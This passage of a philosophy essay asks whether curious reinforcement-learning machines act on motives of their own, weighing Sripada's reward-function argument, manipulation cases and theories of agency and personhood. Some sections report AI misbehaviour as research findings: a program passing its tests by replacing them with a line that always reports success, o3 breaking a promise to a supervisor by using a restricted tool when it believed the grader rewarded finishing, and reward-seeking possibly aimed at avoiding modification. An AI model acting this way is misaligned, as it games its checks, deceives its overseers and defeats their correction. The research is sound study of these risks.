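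### Sripada's argument

Sripada imagines an agent that can get either cheese or grapes. Its reward function gives 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. His argument runs as follows:

1. A reinforcement learning agent's reward function settles what it seeks for its own sake, and a designer or biology specifies that function before the agent learns anything.
2. An agent that knows where its actions lead, and makes no mistakes, can choose only what its reward function favours.
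3. The agent cannot revise its reward function by learning, because learning is measured by that function.
4. An agent with a bad reward function therefore cannot knowingly and competently do good, and cannot learn better aims.
5. So it is not morally responsible for the bad things it does.

The agent might still take the grapes by accident, or because it wrongly predicts that it will find cheese. But if its estimates are accurate and it acts on them without error, it will always take the cheese. Each time it tries the grapes, it earns 0, and training makes it less likely to try them again. No experience could teach it that grapes should earn 10, because the reward function is its only measure of a good experience.

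The reward function doesn't have to list everything the agent will come to care about. Sripada gives the example of a fan of the Detroit Lions football team. Nobody is born with a reward for Lions victories. A child may be born to enjoy displays of athletic skill and time with his father and friends, and become attached to the team because it provides both. The team's results then produce reward signals of their own. Biology specifies in advance only the basis for forming such attachments.

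Philosophers already had general arguments against moral responsibility. In his Consequence Argument, Peter van Inwagen argues that if the distant past and the laws of nature determine what you do, your actions are not up to you. In his Basic Argument, Galen Strawson argues that to be responsible for a choice, you must also be responsible for the desires and principles behind it. Sripada wants an argument that doesn't rely on determinism or Strawson's requirement.

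Sripada moves from step 4 to step 5 by intuition, and some philosophers would dispute the move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Harry Frankfurt's example of Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Unknown to him, a man called Black would have made him do it if Jones had shown signs of deciding otherwise. Jones could not have avoided the action, but he still seems responsible, since Black never had to interfere. If that is right, the cheese agent's inability to choose grapes is not enough to excuse it. Sripada could answer that Jones can at least reconsider his reasons, while the cheese agent cannot reconsider its reward function.

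### From responsibility to self-motivation

An agent can lack moral responsibility and still act on its own motives. People do not generally hold toddlers or animals responsible, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but a toddler who crawls off to empty a cupboard is not under anyone's direct control. Warren's remark about fish also implies that self-motivated activity requires much less than responsibility does. To conclude that curious machines lack self-motivated activity, a critic needs two more premises:

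- The agent really has the aim that its reward function describes. Sripada builds this into his account of an agent's aims, but a trained network might have learned to pursue something else.
- If someone else fixes an agent's basic aims and the agent cannot revise them, that person controls the agent's activity too closely for it to count as self-motivated.

The premise about control is hard to reconcile with Warren's wording, because she asks only for relative independence. A person can choose an agent's aim and still have little control over how the agent pursues it. The Playground robot's engineers, for example, chose learning progress as its reward but did not decide whether it would learn to bite or to bash first.

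"The designer's objective" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the rule the designer wrote or the result the designer wanted. *Reward Function Design*, an essay on choosing rewards for advanced AI, gives the example of a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests. The program can get all the points by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. This satisfies the rule, but the designer wanted working code.

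### Larger worlds and random choices

Sripada considers several ways an agent might escape his argument, including being placed in a richer world. An agent with millions of options can plan, deliberate and control its impulses, and looks much less like a machine that always takes the cheese. Sripada replies that his small example stands for decision problems of any size. Extra options only give the agent more ways to pursue what its reward function rewards.

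That reply works better for responsibility than for self-motivation. In a richer world, the reward function determines less of what the agent does. The designers of the Playground experiment could roughly foresee the robot's activities in a world with two toys. But nobody could have foreseen from the reward for empowerment alone that one agent would build staircases and another would clear the blocks away. If relative independence comes in degrees, a larger world can increase it without any change to the reward function.

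Another proposal is to add chance. An agent that follows its training with probability 0.9 and takes the alternative with probability 0.1 will pick grapes about once in ten choices, but Sripada objects that this only makes it less predictable. The same is true of the Playground robot, which acted at random about a third of the time. Its random movements were no more its own than the ones it chose for their learning progress.

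### Rewards that an agent learns or chooses

An agent might also learn its reward function. It could try several, keep the one that works best, and end up with aims that nobody gave it directly. Sripada replies that judging which one works best requires a higher-order reward function, which someone has to specify in advance. If that function favours cheese-seeking reward functions, the agent cannot knowingly and competently pick one that favours grapes.

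The reply fits most of the machines that adjust their own rewards. Agent57's selector changes the weight given to novelty, but it ranks the options by game score. The search behind the boxes experiment ranked reward functions by meals eaten. The joystick robot picks a new reward function whenever it picks a goal, but learning progress guides its choice of object. In each case, people set the top-level standard, and neither the agent nor the search could change it.

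The argument fits less well when the designer's rule specifies almost nothing about what to value. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a two-billion-parameter language model set its own rewards. Most of the 2,400 training prompts were about the model itself, such as whether it had feelings. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9, with no criteria. Training then strengthened the answers it had rewarded more than the others. For the scoring itself, the model received the same reward for any valid number, high or low. In half the runs, the model was also told in the prompt that it was in training and could use this chance to shape itself.

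Zhong ran the experiment 60 times with the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order, and every run turned out somewhat differently. One model learned to write like a Party loyalist, another to produce strings of hyphenated words, and a third to write that its answers deserved full marks. Zhong calls it a toy project and did not test most of the design choices.

Sripada could point out that Zhong set each answer's reward to whatever number the model named, and that the model could not change this rule. But the rule does not favour loyalty over hyphens. The results depended on the model's existing habits and on chance differences between its ratings. So an agent can be subject to a fixed rule without having its designer's aim. There is also little sign that the models chose their new personalities, since runs under the same conditions went in unrelated directions.

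*Habitats* (2026) describes a system in which objectives evolve. Agents compete in niches, each defined by a generated reward function. An agent trained on one reward can take over another niche if it outperforms the resident specialist there. New objectives keep entering the population throughout a run. But people wrote the rules of the competition, and the objectives change through evolution across a population, not through an individual agent reconsidering what it wants.

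### A purely formal aim

A designer might reward an agent for doing whatever morality requires, rather than for any particular outcome, and give it the ability to work out what morality requires. Sripada imagines an agent that starts with the principle of deceiving others when it benefits from doing so. The agent asks whether it could rationally will that everyone follow this principle, finds that it could not, and gives the principle up. Its reasoning changes its behavior without changing its reward function.

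Sripada replies by describing a "devilish" agent, whose fixed aim is to do whatever its selfish interests require. This agent can follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion about deception, but the conclusion won't motivate it to act. Whether moral reasoning affects an agent's behaviour still depends on the aim it started with.

A designer could give a curious agent a formal aim, such as investigating whatever is worth investigating. OMNI does something similar by using a language model to estimate what is interesting. The agent could then revise its views about which subjects are worth investigating, but it could not decide that something else matters more than investigating unless its aim also allowed that.

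### The comparison with Bayesian learning

In Bayesian learning, two people who start with different degrees of belief will both reach the truth given enough evidence, as long as neither begins completely certain. Perhaps, then, it doesn't matter which reward function an agent starts with, because enough experience would lead it to the right aims.

Sripada objects that the reward function corresponds to a Bayesian learner's standard of accuracy, not to its starting beliefs. Both the reward function and the standard of accuracy stay fixed during learning. The Bayesian learner revises its beliefs, while the reinforcement learner revises its policy and its estimates of future reward.

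One such standard is the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a probability of 0.3 is penalised (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, and one who gave it 0.8 is penalised only 0.04. The first forecaster can learn from rainy days to say 0.8, but neither forecaster could learn from any number of them that squared difference is the wrong measure.

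de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a view on which the comparison works better. He gave his talk at the same symposium the day before Sripada's. He argues that in people and animals, a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable, in the way that light on the retina is evidence about how far away an object is. The mind estimates a hidden quantity, which he calls basic value, and acts to obtain that rather than the signal.

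Suppose someone thinks a doughnut has an 80% chance of being worth 2 to her and a 20% chance of being worth −3. Her estimate of its value is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, so she wants it. She then reads that it contains 600 calories and revises both chances to 50%. Her estimate falls to −0.5, and she no longer wants the doughnut, although she has not tasted it. On this view, she can also discover that her reward signals have been poor evidence of sugar's value.

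If de Font-Reaulx is right about people, reward signals need not determine their aims. But in his account basic value never changes, and people only learn more about it. That learning can fail if the signals are consistently misleading, for example if they always reward sugar when basic value depends on healthy eating. The account also doesn't describe standard reinforcement learning, in which the same number is both the agent's learning signal and its target.

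### Evolution and human curiosity

Human curiosity evolved, and no infant chose to find novelty interesting. If a machine's curiosity is not its own because something outside the machine fixed it, then a person's curiosity is not their own either. Anyone who believes that people's curiosity is their own must therefore reject this argument about machines.

Sripada concludes that if people are reinforcement learning agents, they cannot truly be morally responsible for what they do. He calls it an open empirical question whether they are, though he has defended the claim elsewhere and thinks it should be taken seriously.

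This result is harder to accept for self-motivated activity than for responsibility. Many philosophers already doubt that anyone is fully responsible, but Warren introduced self-motivated activity as one of the traits by which a traveller could recognise people. If human beings had none, the trait would be useless for that purpose. Her qualifier "relatively" avoids the problem, but some machines then qualify too. The comparison with evolution therefore weakens the argument about self-motivation more than it weakens Sripada's own.

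One reply is that people are not reinforcement learning agents. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) explains that a reward function can represent a set of preferences only if they meet five conditions. One is that the agent can rank any two outcomes or count them as equally good. People may not be able to rank happiness against justice, or a walk on the beach against breakfast. If some human values have no common scale, no single reward function captures what people want, and Sripada's first step does not apply to people.

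Another reply is that people can oppose their built-in rewards. *Reward Function Design* gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug, although their brains would reward them for taking it. Some people also take medication, in effect editing their own reward functions to match what they have learned to value. A person with alcoholism may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the drugs' effects.

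Refusing the drug may not be an exception. If it gives 10 points of pleasure today and takes away 1 point on each of the next 30 days, the total is −20, so an agent that gave weight to later rewards would refuse it. Taking disulfiram is a stronger case, because it changes how alcohol feels from then on. Sripada says only that learning cannot revise a reward function, and a person who takes disulfiram revises hers with a pill. She may still be doing it for the sake of other built-in rewards, such as health or her family's affection, but she can influence her own motives in a way the Playground robot could not.

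### Intentional designers and blind processes

The engineers who built the Playground robot intended it to seek learning progress, whereas evolution has no intentions. If that difference matters, people can pass a test of self-motivation that machines fail. Philosophers have studied the difference using cases of manipulation.

In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes Professor Plum, who kills a woman called Ms. White for selfish reasons, in four versions:

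- Neuroscientists control Plum's brain by remote and make him reason selfishly.
- Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and then left him alone.
- His family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- He grew up normally, in a world where earlier events and the laws of nature determine everything he does.

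In each version, Plum wants to kill her, is not acting compulsively and could respond to different reasons. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible when the neuroscientists control him. He then argues that no difference between one version and the next is large enough to make Plum responsible, so the ordinary Plum is not responsible either.

Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006) describes a case of design without remote control or brain surgery. A goddess called Diana assembles a human zygote atom by atom because she has worked out that the person who develops from it, Ernie, will perform a certain action thirty years later. She never interferes again. Another man could grow from an identical zygote that formed by chance and live an identical life. It is hard to see how Ernie could be less responsible than this man, since they have the same desires, reasons and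 abilities.

People who accept that the designer makes no difference draw opposite conclusions about responsibility. Pereboom concludes that neither man is responsible. Michael McKenna, who defends responsibility in a determined world, prefers to accept that even a manipulated Plum may be responsible. The designer also makes no difference to how two robots with identical curiosity code behave, or to whether they can revise their aims. This is true even if an engineer wrote the code for one and random changes to a file produced the code for the other.

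Real designers differ from Diana in ways that matter more than intention does. Diana planned one particular action, while the Playground robot's engineers did not plan which toy it would bite on a given afternoon. But engineers often return to change what they built, which Diana never did. A company that monitors its model and retrains it whenever it dislikes the result has much more control over it than evolution has over any one person, and is closer to the neuroscientists with the remote. Warren's phrase "direct external control" fits this supervision better than it fits a reward function written once and left alone.

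### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Sripada's second step is that a competent agent chooses what its reward function favours. This is true by definition for an ideal agent with perfect estimates, but real training may produce a different kind of agent. In 2022 Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent but doesn't necessarily become its goal. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes one of his examples, a robot that collects rubbish. Training might give the robot a routine for grabbing whatever its rubbish detector finds near the centre of its view. The robot would have this routine because it earned reward in the past, but the routine need not represent reward.

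A trained agent may not aim at what the reward was for. In a well-known experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of a video game level. It learned to run to the right rather than look for the coin. Sripada could say that such an agent is ignorant and so falls outside his claim about knowing choice, but his claim would then cover fewer actual machines, perhaps very few.

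Curious machines differ in whether they use their reward to choose actions. The Playground robot does, because it compares the learning progress of different regions before most of its actions. An agent trained with random network distillation needs the bonus only during training, when its network is being adjusted. Afterwards, the network turns pictures into moves without calculating novelty. The agent may keep exploring out of habit, as the rubbish robot keeps grabbing.

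If Turner's account is right about an agent, the designer's reward function shaped the agent's habits but is not the agent's objective. That would undermine the premise that the agent has the aim its reward function describes.

### Models that side with their grader

Some language models do seem to learn to aim at reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether a model acts on its beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Ordinary behaviour cannot settle this, because a model aiming to satisfy the grader acts the same as one aiming to do what its developers intend whenever the grader favours what they intend.

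The team therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two apart. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as articles and textbook pages. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards one style of programming and the developers prefer another. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The team used training rather than a prompt because a model might disbelieve a prompt or recognise it as a test. Their summary, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the measure as

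grader gap = rate when the grader wants the style − rate when the grader wants the opposite

where each rate is how often the model uses the style. If one copy uses it 80% of the time and the other 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training went on. When the documents set two other authorities, such as users and developers, against each other, the gap changed comparatively little.

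In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

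To check the method, Højmark and colleagues also applied it to a model that had been taught to cheat on tests for reward. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect.

The claim that a capable agent chooses what its reward favours looks roughly right for the late version of o3, but an agent can do this while acting against its designer's objective. The model broke its promise when it believed that its developers wanted honesty but that the grader they used to score it favoured finishing the task.

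Even the rule may not be the model's final aim. The model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues' measure does not distinguish between these motives. A model protecting another goal would have an objective that neither its designers nor its reward function supplied.

These models earned reward for completing tasks, not for curiosity. A model rewarded for curiosity that sought reward in the same way would learn what its training program counts as surprise or progress and try to produce that, whether or not it learned anything about the world.

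### How training spreads an aim

Training can determine what a model does without determining why. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that training leaves motivations even less determined than actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could favour. Researchers have therefore begun to study which motivations become more common and why.

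*Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to suggest that variety in training makes reward-seeking more likely. If an AI practises 100 kinds of task equally often, a habit that works on only one kind is strengthened in about 1% of attempts, whereas working out what the grader rewards could help with all of them. Reward-seeking could then come to dominate even if it were very rare at the start.

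In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues published a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. If so, whether an agent aims at its reward depends partly on the range of tasks its developers chose, and they may produce a reward-seeking agent without intending to.

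Traits can also spread without helping at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + transmission

where z measures the trait in each attempt, w is how much weight training gives that attempt, w̄ is the average weight, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the trait and the weight tend to be high together. The transmission term covers changes in the trait that selection does not cause.

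Suppose a model sometimes opens unfamiliar files before it answers, and does so more often when it also reasons at length. Only the reasoning helps it find the answer. It opens files in five of ten attempts and gets four of those five right, compared with two of the other five. If training doubles the weight of correct attempts, the attempts with opened files have a total weight of 9 and the rest have 7. The share with opened files rises from 50% to 9/16, or about 56%, although opening files made no difference to the answers.

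*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on patterns of activity inside a language model during training on school mathematics. The equation accurately accounted for how the patterns changed, and a pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it grew stronger or weaker.

A model could acquire something like curiosity in this way, even though its developers did not ask for it and the reward function did not include it. The argument that the agent pursues its designer's objective would not apply to that trait. But the model would not have chosen to be curious either, because the trait would have developed from opening files happening to go along with reasoning well.

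## What self-motivation may require beyond an internal reward

If a model became curious by accident, few people would call curiosity its own motive just because nobody designed it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a motive a system's own. Some think the system only has to learn to pursue goals. Others think it must approve of its motives, be able to revise its final aims, find its activity satisfying, keep itself in existence, or act without being under anyone's authority. The six kinds of curious machine meet some of these requirements better than others.

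### Goals that come from learning

Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought comes to govern behaviour only through learning. Suppose a bird pecks at red pellets and finds that they taste good. Its visual system already enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view, and learning connects that state to pecking. The connection forms because the state occurs when red pellets are present, so on Dretske's view the bird now pecks because it thinks a red pellet is there. A thermostat also has an internal state that tracks the temperature, but its manufacturer connected that state to the heating.

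Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets these conditions because it learned from labelled examples to recognise pandas. It has a function, as a heart does, but pursues no goal. Its answer about one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next, and its training supplies the right answer every time. A reinforcement learning system receives only a reward and a new situation, so it has to learn which actions put it in a position to get more reward later.

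Q-learning, the method the boxes agent used, does this by passing credit back from later steps to earlier ones. Suppose the robot in the five-square corridor has learned that stepping right from square 4 is worth 2. Stepping right from square 3 earns nothing, but it leads to square 4, so with γ at 0.9 the program raises its estimate for that step towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The robot learns to take the step because of where it leads. Butlin counts any system that learns this way as an agent with goals. It remains one even if engineers later freeze its network, because its training still explains what it does.

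This account makes agency depend on history. A program that learned to copy a trained agent's moves from recorded examples would not be an agent, even if nobody could tell the two apart by watching them. Nor would a perfect replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp, at least at first. Butlin accepts both results, but anyone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will find them hard to believe. Another difficulty, raised by Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, is that any measurement of a system's agency depends on a chosen frame of reference, which includes, for example, whether the selector counts as part of Agent57.

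The boxes agent and the game-playing agents pass Butlin's test. The climbing agent that built staircases fails because its programmers gave it an exact model of its world, and Butlin excludes systems that only plan with a model they were given. The Playground robot is a doubtful case because it picked whichever action had recently brought the most learning progress, without considering what that action would make possible afterwards. The joystick robot similarly chose each movement for the result of a single attempt.

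A language model trained only to predict the next word also fails this requirement, since its guesses during training don't affect the text it sees next. Reinforcement learning on whole answers changes this, because each word the model writes becomes part of the text it continues from.

### Does having goals amount to self-motivated activity?

Butlin's main example of an agent is DQN, which played Atari games with the score as its only reward. If learned goals were enough for self-motivated activity, nearly every reinforcement learning system would qualify, with or without curiosity.

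Dung's account of autonomy in *Understanding Artificial Agency* is closer to Warren's criterion. He treats autonomy as one of five dimensions of agency, along with goal-directedness, the ability to affect the world without help, planning, and acting for reasons. A system has minimal autonomy if it can start its own behaviour. All animals can, and so can game-playing programs that keep acting without a prompt, but ChatGPT can't, because it does nothing until someone writes to it. A highly autonomous system also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge, and can develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it. Cats qualify because they acquire new preferences during their lives. Dung's reason for these further requirements is that a designer still largely controls a system whose dispositions are mostly built in, which is close to Warren's point about genetic control.

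He also sets a low standard for having a goal. Attributing the goal to a system must help predict or explain what the system does. For part of its run, the most useful description of the Playground robot was that it was trying to bite a toy. Its engineers had not given it that goal, and it later moved on to another. A robot rewarded for biting would have had the goal from the start and kept it. Curiosity makes a difference here because it leads a machine to take up and drop goals that nobody gave it. The robot has a little of what Warren describes, though its range is tiny compared with a cat's and its engineers made biting likely when they gave it a mouth sensor.

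Dung and Butlin disagree about more demanding forms of agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that a system which uses a model of its environment to search ahead may act for reasons. Dung replies that this shows only that the system can calculate which action has the best expected result. He thinks acting for reasons may also require being able to recognise one's reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and approve or reject them.

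### Approving of one's own motives

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt argued that a similar kind of reflection is central to being a person. People, he said, have desires about which of their desires should move them to act. The woman who takes disulfiram wants a drink, but she also wants not to act on that desire. On this account, a motive can be a person's own wherever it came from, if she endorses it. A scientist's curiosity is a product of evolution, but it is her own if she is glad to have it and wants it to guide her work.

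A desire about desires is itself only a desire, so a neuroscientist who could implant Professor Plum's selfishness could also implant his approval of it. Requiring him to approve of that approval doesn't solve the problem, because the further approval could be implanted too. A defender can reply that nobody chooses all their motives from nothing, and that endorsement still distinguishes a willing drinker from an unwilling one. That seems right, but it describes how a person's motives fit together and leaves open who controls them.

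Agent57 shows that a hierarchy of motives is, by itself, little evidence of self-motivation. Its selector chooses among motives only by comparing their past scores, so it has no basis for rejecting a motive that scored well.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, describes a capacity closer to what Frankfurt had in mind. He defines self-reflection as taking an objective view of oneself as an agent in the world, evaluating oneself, and changing oneself as a result. He knew of no research that had tested AI systems for it. There was evidence that language models had a simpler kind of self-knowledge, which does not require approving or disapproving of one's own traits. Models trained to make risky decisions could describe themselves as risk-takers, although the training examples never explicitly mentioned risk-taking.

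An island agent could have written in its notes that it spent too much time on butterflies, then changed its habits. It would still be hard to tell whether the agent had evaluated its motives or was acting out the easily bored character described in its file.

### Revising final aims

Self-motivation may require an agent to be able to reject the aim by which it judges all its motives, not just one of those motives. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) rank robots by how much they decide for themselves. Some robots find a way to achieve a task, while others also break the task into subgoals of their own. Robots built for open-ended learning, the highest level they discuss, generate goals throughout their lives, but under an assigned "meta-task of learning as much as possible". Van Lier and colleagues treat setting final goals as a mark of full or human autonomy.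 *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise reserves "strong autonomy" for agents that can rebuild the goals and values behind their rewards.

Many writers on AI risk think a rational machine would never change its final goal. They argue that an agent evaluates each possible action by its current final goal, and that changing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved. Nick Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent machine that has the goal of making paper clips and converts the whole universe into them. People sometimes change the direction of their lives, but defenders of the argument say this is because people have an untidy mixture of instincts and social influences rather than a truly final goal.

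Totschnig (2020) replies in *Fully Autonomous AI* with two arguments that an agent's goal is not separate from its understanding of the world.

One requirement may be the ability to work out what a goal means. A machine with the goal of making paper clips would have to decide whether a bent piece of wire still counts as one if all the paper is gone, along with everyone who might have clipped it. Its answer would affect how many it made. A precise technical definition would not settle such questions for good, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. Someone given a goal that mentioned phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed was released in burning, would now have to work out what to do about it.

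Self-motivation may also require judging whether a goal is worth pursuing. Totschnig argues that a machine with a general understanding of the world would know that the reason to pursue a goal comes from the values the goal serves. If such a machine had the goal of making paper clips and found no value behind it, it would adopt another goal.

The argument about meaning is the stronger of the two. A smoker can be convinced that there is no good reason to smoke and still want a cigarette. A machine could conclude that its goal was worthless and keep pursuing it, like Sripada's devilish agent. Totschnig needs a reason to think this judgement would change what the machine wants, and a general understanding of values does not obviously provide one.

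The argument about meaning applies only to goals that an agent has to interpret. The Playground robot did not have to interpret learning progress, because its program calculated it by subtracting one average from another. That calculation would have stayed the same however much the robot had learned. Totschnig regards goals chosen under a fixed order of preferences as merely subordinate, and the joystick robot's goals fit that description.

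Voyager is different because people stated its aim in words. GPT-4 had to judge which discoveries counted as diverse, and a model with another view of diversity would have followed the same instruction differently. The island agents had even more to interpret, because describing someone as curious and easily bored specifies very little. An aim written in ordinary language therefore leaves more room for revision than any of the formulas for curiosity, though a model may not use all of that room. During Voyager's run, GPT-4 learned only from what its prompts contained.

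### Finding an activity satisfying

Psychologists in Ryan and Deci's tradition, self-determination theory, would look for something else, because they explain intrinsic motivation by the satisfaction an activity brings, especially when it meets people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness (connection with others). *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) uses these three needs to design incentives for personal AI agents, but states that the terms do not describe anything the agents experience.

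A reward signal might seem to be the obvious machine counterpart of satisfaction. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 talk, examines what a state would have to do to count as a feeling that something is good or bad. He suggests that it must:

- pick out something that is happening or that the system imagines, such as an action, a situation or an object;
- motivate behaviour that amounts to an evaluation of that thing, such as continuing an action, avoiding a situation or approaching an object;
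- feed into further thinking, and not trigger an action directly (he is less sure of this one);
- be conscious.

A person stops touching a bruise because it feels bad. But when someone turns left at a junction out of habit, the junction triggers the turn without the person evaluating anything.

The reward signal in ordinary training does badly on this test. A simple network receives a picture and produces a move, and the training program uses the reward to adjust the network only afterward. The reward makes no difference to how the network processed that picture, so it could not have been a feeling about the picture. This also applies to the novelty bonus in random network distillation.

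Other parts of an AI system come closer. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has a network that evaluates board positions it might reach, and these evaluations affect which moves it considers while it plays, without any reward. DQN's estimates are a poorer match because they are the end product of weighing up actions, which makes them more like an urge to act than a feeling about something.

By the same reasoning, the climbing agent has one of the better candidates among the curious machines. Before each move, it estimated how many positions it could reach from each situation it might enter, then used those estimates to choose. The Playground robot also compared options before acting, but it rated the actions themselves, so its ratings look more like DQN's. These comparisons concern only what the states do, so they don't show that anything in either machine is conscious, and Butlin offers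 no test for that here.

Warren listed consciousness as a separate trait, which is also a reason to leave felt satisfaction out of her criterion of self-motivated activity altogether. If self-motivated activity already required feeling, any being that showed it would also be conscious, and the traveller would gain less from checking for both. Requiring felt satisfaction fits Ryan and Deci's meaning of "intrinsic motivation" better than Warren's meaning of "self-motivated".

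### Keeping oneself going

Enactive theorists, who explain the mind by how a living body interacts with its surroundings, think motives begin with survival. A bacterium must constantly take in food and rebuild itself or it will die, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, whatever anyone else thinks. The idea draws on Hans Jonas's 1966 book *The Phenomenon of Life*, and Tom Froese and Tom Ziemke applied it to AI in 2009.

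The same year, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions for being an agent, which *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) lists as individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry. Roughly, the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity, have its own standards for whether that activity succeeds or fails, and be the one that regulates its exchanges with the world. In 2025, Barandiaran and Almendros assessed language models against these conditions and concluded that they are not autonomous.

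Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, apply the idea to reinforcement learning. Sutton co-wrote the field's standard textbook with Barto, so this criticism comes from within the field. They ask separately whether a system evaluates its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses is its own. A program that learns from labelled pictures meets neither condition. A heating controller continually checks how close it is to a target, but someone else set that target. A reinforcement learning agent goes further and learns from the consequences whether its behaviour was good, but the standard still comes from outside, through the reward function. They think intrinsic rewards loosen this dependence because they fix what counts as success less rigidly in advance, but that full autonomy in the enactive sense "remains unrealized".

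According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), the strictest enactive theorists require a metabolism, while others would accept an artificial system that maintains itself by different means. *OpenLife* (2026), which aims to build language-model agents with lifelike autonomy, defines such autonomy as acting in ways that contribute to one's own continued existence. It is unclear what an artificial agent would have to maintain. Rafiee and Sutton mention its battery, hardware and learned skills as possibilities.

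On this account, a robot that looks for a charging point has a better claim to having motives of its own than one that looks for surprises. Oudeyer and Kaplan's test for intrinsic motivation gives the opposite ranking. Robert White would also have objected, because he thought exploration was a motive that serves no bodily need.

None of the curious machines clearly maintains itself. The boxes agent becomes hungry, but it lives just as long whether or not it eats. Belikov recommends limited energy, which would change that only if running out ended the agent. The climbing agent comes closest, because it dug shelters and built dams that kept it alive. But its body needed no upkeep, and it protected itself because a dead agent can't reach new positions.

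Butlin argues against the related claim that only living, self-maintaining systems have the interests needed for good and bad feelings. Animals have such feelings about events outside themselves, including reproduction. What a being experiences depends on what goes on inside it, and a non-living system could have the same internal processes behind those feelings, so being alive should not be necessary.

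The example of reproduction also works for motives. A Pacific salmon swims upriver to spawn and then dies, so its strongest motive does not serve its survival. An enactive theorist can answer that only a creature that had kept itself alive for years, as the salmon had, could have acquired that motive. Butlin's other step, about copying the internal processes, is meant to rule out this answer. But it will persuade only people who already accept that a mind depends on what happens inside the system, which enactive theorists reject.

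### Acting under nobody's authority

Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls an agent delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, and autonomous if nobody does. A mandate is a record of what the agent may do on a person's behalf, which that person can revoke. The distinction doesn't depend on where the agent's goals came from or what it is made of. A self-driving car is delegated under this definition because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent that learns a game by playing against itself is autonomous, even though engineers built it and gave it its goal.

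Owning an agent differs from holding a mandate over it. The owner of an autonomous agent can still shut it down, and Ferreira thinks every agent should have an identifiable owner who can do so. He says an agent must at least have lasting commitments, perceive its situation, make some appraisal of what matters in it, choose within limits, and learn from results. A thermostat doesn't meet this minimum, but its setting can still count as a small mandate because someone has given the thermostat a task and can change or cancel that task.

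This account separates machines that the others group together. Voyager acted under a revocable instruction to make discoveries. A language model that answers a user's mathematics problems also works under a mandate, even if its training rewarded only its own certainty. The Playground robot and the island agents were not acting on anyone's behalf. The file for the island agents described their character as curious but did not assign them a job.

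Authority matters a great deal in deciding who must answer for a machine's behaviour, but it explains little about the machine's motives. If Voyager's operators gave up their right to change its instruction, it would count as autonomous under Ferreira's test, yet it would keep collecting the same items for the same reasons. The version of Plum whom neuroscientists programmed at the start of his life and then left alone would also pass. The test does capture part of Warren's phrase "direct external control", which concerns a present relationship more than a past one. But it misses the part of her definition about genes, because an agent will pass regardless of what goal was installed before its first step.

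### Personhood without self-made goals

Ward proposes three conditions that any AI person must meet. The first is agency, which means that the system adapts its behaviour in a wide range of environments to achieve coherent goals, so that it is useful to describe it as having beliefs and aims. The second is a theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe and want, along with the language to communicate with them. The third is self-awareness, which includes knowing facts about oneself, knowing that they apply to oneself, introspection, and self-reflection.

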